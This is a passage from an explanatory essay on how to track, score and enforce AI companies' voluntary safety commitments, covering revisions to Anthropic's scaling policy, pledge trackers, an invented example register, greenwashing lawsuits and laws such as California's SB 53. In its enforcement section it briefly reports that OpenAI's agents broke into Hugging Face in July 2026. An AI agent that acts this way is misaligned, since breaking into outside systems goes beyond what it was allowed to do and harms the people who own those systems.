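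1. When did the company make the change? A revision long before any model approaches the threshold is less suspicious than one just before a release or just after a missed deadline. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months.
2. What reason did it give? New evidence about a risk or a test can justify changing the text. The cost of compliance, or pressure from rivals, usually explains why a company wants a weaker promise.
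3. Where did it disclose the change? The summary that most readers see should state what the company removed as well as what it added.
4. Is the new text at least as easy to check? Someone outside the company should be able to tell at least as well as before whether it has complied.
5. Who approved it? Approval means more if it comes from someone who doesn't benefit from a looser rule.

Timing and ease of checking deserve the most weight, because outsiders can determine both from the documents. A company can easily give a reason for a change, and several of Anthropic's reasons are partly right. The table applies the questions to two changes that Anthropic described as clarifying its policy.

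| Question | Dropping the promise to define the next tier (version 2.1, March 2025) | Stating what "doubling" progress means (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 52 days before the first release under ASL-3 | Seven months before Anthropic declared the threshold met |
| Reason | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | Readers had noticed two possible meanings |
| Disclosure | Changelog only | Changelog and updates page |
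| Ease of checking | Lower, because "reconsider" replaced a definition with a deadline | Higher, because one measure replaced two possible ones |
| Approval | The board, after consulting a trust | The board, after consulting a trust |
| Result | Weakening | Clarification |

The March 2025 change fails even though the reason for it is respectable. Even if thresholds don't come in levels, Anthropic could have promised to write warning-sign tests for each new threshold by a stated point. It promised only to reconsider its list, which it could do quickly and without changing anything.

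In its April 2026 change, Anthropic took "doubling" to refer to the overall pace of AI progress rather than the productivity of researchers. This is the looser meaning. It makes the threshold harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily double the pace. But Anthropic had already used the overall pace in 2024, when it defined a dramatic acceleration as about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in a year, compared with its estimate of 35-fold for an average year. The new wording therefore confirmed an existing meaning. The company was slightly less candid about how much it had changed. It wrote on its updates page that the substance had not changed significantly, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

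Board approval doesn't show whether a revision clarifies a threshold or weakens it, because Anthropic's board approves every revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it accountable. Version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, but its role in changes to the policy itself is still only consultative.

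The July 2026 rewording of the same threshold is harder to classify. Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. If progress would have fallen by half without AI but stays level with it, AI has doubled the pace, yet this doesn't count under version 3.4. Anthropic explained the change frankly and argued, reasonably, that steady progress is not the runaway improvement it wants to detect. But outsiders can't easily measure what progress would have been without AI, and the company made the change a week before the date of the models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's declaration in November counts in its favour, because it shows that the threshold could still be met after the rewording, but it's still unclear whether the earlier wording would have required that declaration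 in July.

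## Building a tracker and scoring follow-through

Following twenty signatories for several years requires a tracker, a public record of who promised what, by when, and what evidence of follow-through exists. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best worked example. It scored all 16 signatories of an earlier pledge, the eight voluntary commitments on product safety, security and public trust that AI companies began making to the White House in 2023. Many of those commitments were vague rather than open-ended, but the same method works for a promised standard once its deadline has passed.

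### The procedure, in order

1. Archive the pledge on the day of signing. AGORA based its summary of the Seoul commitments on a copy from 22 September 2024, four months after the summit, so that copy can't rule out earlier edits. The White House accord's December deadlines are easier to lose, because the White House published them in a post on X, as Stan reports. Companies also take pages down. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that The Midas Project noticed the 2023 commitments had gone from Anthropic's site. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them.
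2. Split the pledge into yes-or-no indicators, in the pledge's own words where possible. Give each signatory one permanent identifier, since names change. Hiscott and Hendrycks list xAI among the accord's six signatories, where Stan lists SpaceX.
3. Decide what counts as evidence before looking for any. The rule should cover press reports, leaks and companies' private answers, and say how to score silence.
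4. Set a deadline for each indicator and a cut-off date for evidence. Wang and colleagues stopped at 31 December 2024, which gave the first signatories 17 months to act and Apple, which signed in July 2024, only five.
5. Have two people score every indicator separately, and publish how often they agreed.
6. Send each company its draft scores and print its reply. A reply may point to evidence that the scorers missed, but a claim of compliance isn't enough by itself. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that, because they read the commitment as going beyond public disclosure.
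7. Keep every version of every document. Anthropic publishes a page on how it meets its voluntary commitments. In August 2025, its first entry was the Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026, the entry also named a Frontier Compliance Framework, a much thinner document that, according to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote to satisfy a California law. Only someone with both versions can see that a second document had joined the first.
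8. Never delete a lapsed pledge. Mark it with a date and a reason, because deletion makes the record look better than it was, as it did with SBTi's early list.

### From eight commitments to 480 judgements

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and judged 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

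The seventh commitment shows how commitments were split into indicators. In it, companies promised "generally" to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children and work to manage the risks of AI. Each of the first four promises became an indicator. The fifth did not, and it is hard to imagine a document that could have shown whether a company had kept it.

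Each indicator then needed a test. To pass on trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. The test for protecting children was much easier, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta passed because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Splitting a vague promise into indicators makes it possible to score, but a score of 1 may still mean only that the company took some step.

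Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Two people who each answered yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half, so the scorers were roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. They blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments. All four researchers then discussed the other 117 judgements until they agreed. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of one or two indicators between companies means little.

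### The arithmetic behind the averages

| Result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| Apple, the lowest | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| All companies | 256 of 480 | 53% |
| Securing model weights, from the abstract | 8 of 48 | 17% |
| Securing model weights, from the detailed scores | 11 of 48 | 23% |

The commitment to secure model weights had three indicators, so 16 companies could earn 48 points. The two figures differ because the paper's introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for this commitment, while the detailed scores give it all three. The overall average hardly changes (253 of 480 would still be 53%), but Palantir's score could be 11 or 14 out of 30. Readers can find the discrepancy because the researchers published every judgement, as a tracker should.

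The average score also depends on whether indicators or commitments are weighted equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and third-party reporting of weaknesses has two, so with equally weighted indicators, public reporting counts for more than three times as much. Giving each of the eight commitments equal weight lowers the average from 53% to 49%.

Giving companies full points for indicators that don't apply to them raises their scores. Eight of the companies made no models that generate sound or pictures, yet each got all four points for watermarking such content. Removing those 32 points from both the points earned and the points possible lowers the overall score to 224 of 448 (50%). Anthropic's score falls from 24 of 30 (80%) to 20 of 26 (77%). A tracker should mark such indicators "not applicable" and leave them out of the calculation.

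### What silence does to a score

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that kept any of its other commitments without disclosing it would still have scored 0 on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the rule, arguing that the pledge was public and high-profile and that companies can raise their scores by disclosing more. The rule also treats companies equally, since having more leaks or press coverage doesn't affect a company's score.

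Adobe's score of 11 out of 30, for example, depends heavily on that choice. For nine of its 19 zeros, the researchers found something relevant that fell short, such as research on fairness that they did not count as safety research. For the other ten, they wrote "No relevant evidence found."

| Treatment of the ten silent items | Calculation | Adobe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11 of 30 | 37% |
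| Leave them out | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Assume that Adobe did all ten | 21 of 30 | 70% |

The last row is surely too generous, and leaving out silent items would reward a company for hiding its failures. How to score silence depends on what the company promised. If it promised to publish something, silence counts as failure, so one can read METR's count of twelve published frameworks as a count of promises kept. If it promised to do something in private, such as limit who can access its model weights, the entry should read "no public evidence". The headline figure can still count that entry as not shown, as long as the tracker prints the range beside it.

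### Why a high score doesn't prove that the pledge worked

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that sells a model would do that anyway. All 16 also got a point for joining a safety forum because they all belonged to the same US government consortium.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Signing two months earlier is unlikely to explain the gap. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74% and non-members 41%, but its members are leading developers that might have scored well anyway.

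As with Responsible Care, estimating a pledge's effect requires earlier scores and a comparison with companies that did not sign. In an invented example, signatories' scores rise from 40% to 60% over two years, while non-signatories' scores rise from 35% to 50%. The signatories gain 20 points, but only five more than the others, and even those five might reflect which companies chose to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend an easier partial remedy, in which each company reports about six months after signing on what it did for each commitment and whether it changed anything.

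### Grades from a panel of seven

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses expert judgement in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed. They could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain results to get each company's overall score. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and Mistral scored lowest, at 0.33.

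The most important finding for tracking pledges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust requirements based on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid on similar commitments. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

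Asking only whether a company has a framework would have missed all this, since the four companies had frameworks before and after the change. Experts can also notice that a threshold is too high or a test too easy, even if no indicator covers it. A yes-or-no tracker can catch some of these changes if it has a separate indicator for the pause clause and applies the test for revisions to each new version.

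Expert grades are much harder to check. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a company's score. The reviewers don't use fixed weights, so nobody can recalculate a grade from the evidence. Comparisons with earlier editions are also unreliable, because this one added two indicators and a new panel member. The report is also inconsistent about letter grades, listing OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

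Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members of the panel share serious concerns about advanced AI. In the same article, Mistral objects that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about a grade for overall safety, but a score for whether Mistral published the thresholds it promised at Seoul is easier to defend because the objection doesn't apply to it.

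The Index also measures more than follow-through. It grades companies on plans for existential safety that they may never have promised, and reviewers gave some credit to companies without a framework just for signing commitments, which a tracker of promises should not do. It is probably best to use yes-or-no indicators for whether a company delivered, and a panel with published individual grades for the quality of the text.

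### Watching for changes

The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six of the 16 companies got an F. Ten fell short on at least one component of the promise. Meta was among the ten although it had published a framework by then, so the tracker required more than publishing a framework.

The group's other tracker, Watchtower, follows changes to companies' safety policies as well as violations of them. Gallagher sorts the failures Watchtower has found by whether the company evaded the rules, ignored them or changed them. These labels are useful, but each is an accusation that the company may dispute. A tracker should first record the old wording, the new wording, the date and the company's explanation, so that a reader who rejects the label can still use the entry.

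Open Terms Archive has checked the terms of major generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, and its collection covers 56 documents from 12 services. Automated checks like these would catch an unannounced edit to a safety framework within hours, but a person would still have to decide whether the edit weakened the framework.

Some checks need hardly any interpretation. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the safety reports for the next three major releases, up to GPT-6 Astra, and found none of the 12 expected entries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and that its older Preparedness Framework, which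 it had used to assess the models, remained the foundation of its approach. The check covers only public reports, so it can't show whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately.

A tracker that reports only violations favors companies that make vague promises. OpenAI could be criticized because it had named four categories and three tiers, while a company that had promised to "take risk seriously" would have had a clean record. Each company's entry should therefore also show how many of its promises can be tested.

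### What outsiders can't see

Wang and colleagues gave most companies 0 for securing model weights, and the Future of Life Institute does not grade this because companies rarely disclose enough. Readers of either assessment cannot tell whether a thief could steal a model. An auditor with access to a company's systems could find out and publish a verdict without describing the defences.

Surveys can fill some gaps. The institute sent companies 35 questions in April 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Reviewers got some of their information about whistleblowing at Google DeepMind and Meta from these replies. The survey also asked about financial ties between companies and their outside testers, which affect how much to trust a test's results.

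OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a model. It said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An indicator that covered only whether outsiders had tested the model before release would have recorded a yes and missed the internal use before testing was complete.

The institute can't verify the answers, and companies can stop responding. xAI did not reply to this survey, though it had replied to every earlier one. Still, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies.

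Employees may know that a test in a safety report was rushed or never took place, but a written whistleblowing policy doesn't guarantee that they can say so. Reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, and they criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A tracker that uses inside information should label it and keep it separate from entries that any reader can confirm.

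### An invented register of ten pledges

The companies and dates below are invented. The register shows the status of each promise on 1 November 2026, and all its dates fall in that year. "Delivered" here means that the company kept the promise in full and on time, whether the promise was about conduct or publication. "Lapsed" means that the company withdrew, or that the deadline passed without evidence that it had kept any part of the promise.

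| | Company | Promise | Due | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Publish thresholds | 31 March | All thresholds, 20 March | Delivered |
| 2 | Birch | Publish thresholds | 31 March | All thresholds, 30 March | Delivered |
| 3 | Cedar | Publish thresholds | 31 March | All thresholds, 2 July | Late |
| 4 | Elm | Publish thresholds | 31 March | A document without thresholds, 28 March | Partial |
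| 5 | Fir | Publish thresholds | 31 March | Withdrew, 10 February | Lapsed |
| 6 | Alder | Test its next model for four risks before release | 12 May | Results for all four, 8 May | Delivered |
| 7 | Birch | Test its next model for four risks before release | 3 June | Results for two, 1 June | Partial |
| 8 | Cedar | Limit access to model weights | 30 June | Nothing public, no reply | Lapsed |
| 9 | Alder | Hire an outside auditor | 31 December | None needed yet | Not yet due |
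| 10 | Birch | Hire an outside auditor | 31 December | None needed yet | Not yet due |

Three calculations give very different rates:

| Method | Calculation | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, out of all pledges | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Delivered, out of pledges already due | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Delivered, late or partial, out of pledges already due | 6 of 8 | 75% |

The tracker should publish 38%. The 30% figure counts Alder and Birch as having failed to hire auditors, although their deadline is still two months away, so the rate would drop whenever a company signed a new commitment. The 75% figure counts Elm's document, which has no thresholds, the same as Alder's complete one. If the tracker also deleted the two lapsed pledges, it could report six out of six.

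The count in each status should appear next to the headline rate, since a reader may reasonably care that Cedar published in the end. The report should also show how a company's silence affects the rate. If Cedar does limit access to its weights and did so on time, the rate is four out of eight, or 50%. The register also mixes promises to deliver texts with promises about conduct. Companies delivered two of the five texts that were due but kept only one of the three promises about conduct, and a larger register should report those rates separately.

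Cedar's first entry would have read "lapsed" from April until July. The tracker should change the status to "late" when the thresholds appear and keep the earlier entry with its dates. Fir stays in the denominator even though it left before the deadline. Otherwise, any company could improve the group's record by withdrawing in time.

By the same rule, the White House accord doesn't yet have a follow-through rate. The December schedule contains five items for each of six companies, and in the first week of December 2026 all 30 entries are "not yet due". Eighteen are due on 31 December and twelve on 31 January. Hiring an auditor should be a separate entry from finishing an audit, which has no deadline. For the board committee's review, companies promised only to "aim" to hold a meeting, so whoever runs the tracker has to decide before 31 January whether a company that tried to hold one and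 failed has kept its promise.

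## Enforcing a pledge whose content came later

A tracker can show that a company missed its deadline, but somebody still has to hold the company accountable. Anyone can send a letter, but stronger measures such as fines can be sought by only a few officials and require more proof, most of which has to come from a written text. If nobody has written the standard, or the signatory wrote it loosely, the strongest measures are the hardest to use.

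| Means | Who can act | What they must show | How a missing or self-written standard gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Anyone, though only officials can compel an answer | Nothing | The company can reply that it is still working on the text |
| Publicity | Anyone | Facts that will survive a denial | A weak threshold is harder to report than a missed date |
| Removal from a list | Whoever keeps the list | That the signatory missed a requirement | Nobody can fail a company that sets its own requirement |
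| Conditions in a contract or loan | Buyers and lenders | Breach of a term | The term needs a measure that both sides accept |
| Consumer law | Regulators and, in some countries, campaign groups | A claim likely to mislead buyers | A vague claim is hard to prove false |
| Securities law | Regulators, and investors who traded | A false statement that mattered to investors, often with proof of intent or recklessness | Courts treat broad aims as aspirations |
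| A statute on safety frameworks | A named official | Breach of the company's own text | The company can write a text that it can hardly breach |

### Letters, headlines and lists

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of 15 US states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states did not have to prove anything before writing. A letter gets the most information from a company when its questions are about things that already exist, such as the date of a test or who approved a release. A company that has not written its thresholds can reply that work is under way, so the letter should also include questions about who is writing them and when the board will see a draft.

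Even a subpoena may not produce a full answer. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the same attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Publicity depends on the press being willing to report a broken pledge. It reported on only three of the 88 companies that missed their 2020 climate targets, so anyone tracking a pledge should bring journalists a finished finding, with the pledge's original text and date, rather than wait for them to notice.

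SBTi could mark pledges as lapsed because it owned the list and had published a rule for doing so. The Seoul commitments have no clause that lets anyone remove a signatory.

### Conditions in a contract or a loan

A buyer or lender can make a broken promise cost money without going to court. The Italian utility Enel issued bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if the company missed an emissions target. In 2023 Enel emitted 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour against a target of 148, and the rate went up.

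Enel and its lenders agreed on the metric and the target in advance. A lender to an AI developer could not do the same for "intolerable" risk, but it could tie the interest rate to whether the developer publishes thresholds by a certain date. A government department that buys AI services could likewise refuse to renew a contract until the supplier has published them. Neither the lender nor the department would need to know what a good threshold looks like, but they would have to specify minimum content so that the company could not meet the condition with a page of generalities.

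Few customers can impose such terms alone. A hospital that needs a particular model has little leverage over its supplier, whereas the US State Department could make membership of the private security association a condition of a very large contract.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Under consumer law, whether a company's promise is deceptive depends mostly on what was true when the company made it. The promise is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it or had no reasonable basis for thinking it could. Failing to keep a promise is not enough to make it deceptive, since the company may have meant to keep it and run into trouble.

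The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that would affect their choice. The FTC does not have to prove the company meant to mislead. Australian law puts more of the burden on the company by treating its statements about the future as misleading unless it had reasonable grounds for making them.

Suppose a company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and assigned a team to write thresholds, but missed the summit deadline. It had reasonable grounds for its promise, so its failure was not a deception. A company that signed without assigning anyone to the job might have deceived people, but the proof would be in internal messages that outsiders rarely see.

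A consumer-law case becomes much easier if the company leaves the promise on its website after dropping it, because readers will think the page describes current policy, and it doesn't. The same is true if a company says it follows its framework when it doesn't. It therefore helps to look for statements in the present tense.

The FTC can hold a company to a standard the company wrote itself. For decades it has treated a broken privacy policy as a deceptive practice, even where no law required the company to have a policy. The penalty for a first deception is weak, because the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 because it had been under such an order since 2012.

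### TotalEnergies: an ambition on a sales page

In March 2022, Greenpeace France and two other campaign groups sued the oil company TotalEnergies over its "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, which it had advertised when it changed its name from Total. According to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025), TotalEnergies argued that most of the statements were institutional communications with no direct link to consumers, that the wording was aspirational, and that "carbon neutrality" had no universally accepted definition for private companies. Any signatory of an open-ended commitment would want to use the last argument.

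In its ruling of 23 October 2025, the Paris Judicial Court (2025) largely accepted the first argument. The judges reviewed 30 communications on carbon neutrality and the energy transition. They found that 18 did not contain the disputed claims and that nine gave information about the company without promoting a product, including a video about the new name and social media posts that repeated the company's climate reports. The other three were on the website where a subsidiary sells gas and electricity to French households, one of them on a page headed "The 5 good reasons to choose us".

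The soft wording did not help for those three, because the judges held that "ambition" and "commitment" mean the same thing to a consumer. The lack of a binding standard for companies did not matter either, because the question was what a customer would understand. The judges took the meaning of carbon neutrality from the Paris climate agreement and the work of the UN's climate scientists, and noted that the company's own board had referred to the same goal. Bloomberg Law's *TotalEnergies Gets Court Rebuke for Misleading Net Zero Vow* (2025) explains that the claims were misleading because TotalEnergies did not disclose that it was following its own scenario, in which it kept increasing its oil and gas production.

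The company lost little. Insurance Journal's *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (2025) reports that it had to publish a link to the ruling for 180 days, pay each of the three groups €8,000 and cover €15,000 of their legal costs, with penalties of up to €20,000 a day if it did not comply. The payments came to €39,000 after three and a half years. According to Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025), the court rejected the claims about 41 of the 44 communications and ordered the removal of a single statement. Two of the three misleading texts were already offline. AFP's *TotalEnergies declines to appeal ruling on 'misleading' climate claims* (2025) reports that the company accepted the decision the next day and said it would replace the paragraphs with a factual description of its work.

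### Santos: a roadmap for investors

The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group, lost a similar case four months later. Santos, an Australian gas producer, had told investors it had a plan to cut its own emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. The ACCR argued that Santos had left out key assumptions, such as its reliance on carbon capture, and had no reasonable grounds for the targets.

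On 17 February 2026, Justice Markovic of the Federal Court dismissed every claim and ordered the ACCR to pay Santos's costs. *ACCR v Santos* (Turnbull, Button and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result depended on who was reading. The judge pictured an investor interested in climate change but without scientific training, who knew that oil and gas companies change their plans as technology and regulation develop. Such a reader would see a "roadmap" as uncertain and would not assume that Santos had done detailed economic modelling. The judge called net zero by 2040 a prediction of what Santos could do if markets, technologies and regulation developed as it expected, in a passage quoted in AICD's *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*.

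Santos still had to show reasonable grounds, and it did. The judge accepted preliminary research on the future market for hydrogen and gave weight to the several years of governance and expert advice behind the targets. Records of how a company set a target are therefore useful evidence for either side.

The ACCR said the ruling puts "an enormous burden on investors to interrogate the true meaning of corporate disclosures". The complaint seems fair, because few investors can question a company about its assumptions. The ACCR filed a notice of appeal on 17 March 2026.

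The two courts applied different laws to different facts, so their rulings don't conflict. But together they suggest that a safety framework is a weak basis for a deception case. Developers write frameworks for specialists, publish them on pages that don't sell anything, and include many warnings that the science may change. A claim on a subscription page that a model is safe, or that the company tests every model before release, would be easier to challenge, so a tracker should archive those pages too.

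The French judges' answer to the defence that no standard existed may also not carry over to AI. They could turn to the Paris Agreement for the meaning of carbon neutrality. But no treaty or scientific body has settled what "intolerable" risk means, so a developer that promised to avoid it could argue that the word means whatever its own framework says.

### Europe's rule on claims about the future

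Under European Union Directive 2024/825, which applies from 27 September 2026, a claim to consumers about future environmental performance is misleading unless clear, public and verifiable commitments support it. The company must set out these commitments in a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, dates and resources. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

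A company that advertises an open-ended environmental commitment to consumers can hardly meet these conditions. In 2019 a company could tell customers that it would reach net zero under a standard that SBTi had yet to write, but today it would need its own measurable plan before running the advertisement. A claimant can also ask for the plan and the expert's report instead of having to prove that the company lacked good grounds. If the plan and report don't exist, the advertising claim is misleading.

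A weak plan may still satisfy the new rule. TotalEnergies told the Paris court that its plan had precise indicators, outside verification and annual publication, so under the rule the argument might have shifted to whether the plan was realistic. The directive also excludes reports to investors and does not cover AI safety. A legislature could copy most of the wording for an AI rule, but it would first have to find independent experts who could verify a safety plan.

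### Misleading investors

In the United States, investors can sue over a false statement that mattered to the share price, but they usually have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless. They must also have bought or sold shares and lost money. They have no case over a broken safety promise that never affected the share price.

Courts are reluctant to read a company's ethical code as a statement of fact. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's standards of business conduct, which he had publicly promoted. Investors sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them because such a code is "inherently aspirational". Courts would probably treat a framework full of "may" and "aim to" the same way, but they might not if it promised a particular test before every release.

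Predictions get further statutory protection if the company includes meaningful warnings with them. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, so a developer takes a greater risk by repeating a safety promise in an IPO prospectus than by posting it on a blog. Lawyers who know this will add warnings or cut the promise.

### California makes the company's own text binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, avoids most of these problems of proof by making a company's framework itself enforceable. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law requires "large frontier developers" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500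 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. But the law doesn't set a threshold or require any particular safeguard, so the company still writes the standard.

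A large developer commits a violation if it:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a serious incident as required;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law does not define how to count violations. If a company skips a required test for a model and then releases three versions of it, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or three.

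The second item has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception does not cover the fourth, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still have broken the law. Fortune (2026) reported The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had violated SB 53. OpenAI defended the release by calling its framework's wording ambiguous. To win a case over the release, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court to reject OpenAI's reading, but would not have to show bad faith.

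Under SB 53, a company may tighten or loosen its framework at any time without anyone's approval, and nothing in the text bars a change just before a release. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could apparently loosen a rule, launch a model under the new version and publish the change a few weeks later. The law doesn't prevent a company from weakening its framework, but it does require disclosure, which the Seoul commitments only requested.

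The Attorney General also needs a way to find out about a breach. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must keep the full version for five years. Its summaries of risk from models it uses internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Employees are therefore an important source of information. If staff who assess or manage the most serious risks report a violation to the Attorney General, the company may not punish them. It must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

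### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the US state bills that became law matched what the industry was already doing, while the most demanding ones failed. That helps explain why these laws enforce companies' frameworks but set little of what those frameworks contain.

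Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk" whether or not they sign. Following the code is one way to show compliance, and a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show it by other means.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
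| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary where that helps to reduce risk |
| Required content | An approach to each of ten subjects | Close to California's | Measurable risk tiers, with at least one the model has not reached |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
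| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU requires more of a company's framework than California does, but makes less of it public. In the rules on thresholds, which METR quotes side by side, a signatory of the code must define "measurable" tiers, while a company in California must describe how it defines thresholds. A framework that relied entirely on expert judgement might satisfy SB 53 but would be hard to defend under the code.

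Mistral and IBM have signed the code without publishing a framework for severe risks. This is not necessarily a breach, because only a signatory with a systemic-risk model must have a framework, and it must submit that framework to the AI Office. Meta has published a framework but has not signed the code. A tracker should therefore record separately whether a company has signed, whether it has a framework that regulators can see, and whether it has published one.

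### One framework for the law and another for everything else

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what the law would formalize, and wrote that covered models would "be legally held to this standard". In December, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, and the Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

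Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this account, nobody can enforce Anthropic's more detailed policy, and the framework that the state can enforce requires very little. An auditor who checked the framework would probably report full compliance. Gallagher fears that if even the company with the best reputation for safety treats a binding law as a reason to commit to less, other developers will do the same.

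Anthropic describes the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. It says the voluntary policy can set out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. This is partly reasonable, because a company that has to defend every sentence in court will not write down a goal it has only an even chance of reaching, and the public may learn more from an ambitious document than from a cautious one.

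The compliance framework imposes weaker duties than version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but it covers more kinds of risk. As Anthropic described it in December, the framework covers hacking, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed all three from version 3.0 of the policy two months later.

Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from Anthropic's legal framework probably made less difference to the promise to pause than critics suggest. If the policy had been the legal framework, the company could still have dropped the pause in February 2026 by publishing the change and a justification, which it did anyway. The separation matters more for breaches, because Anthropic can miss a deadline in its voluntary policy without facing a claim that it broke its legal framework.

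The protection may be incomplete, though. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That also fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the Attorney General could argue that both documents count. The law also bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could break it by falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy, whichever document was its official framework.

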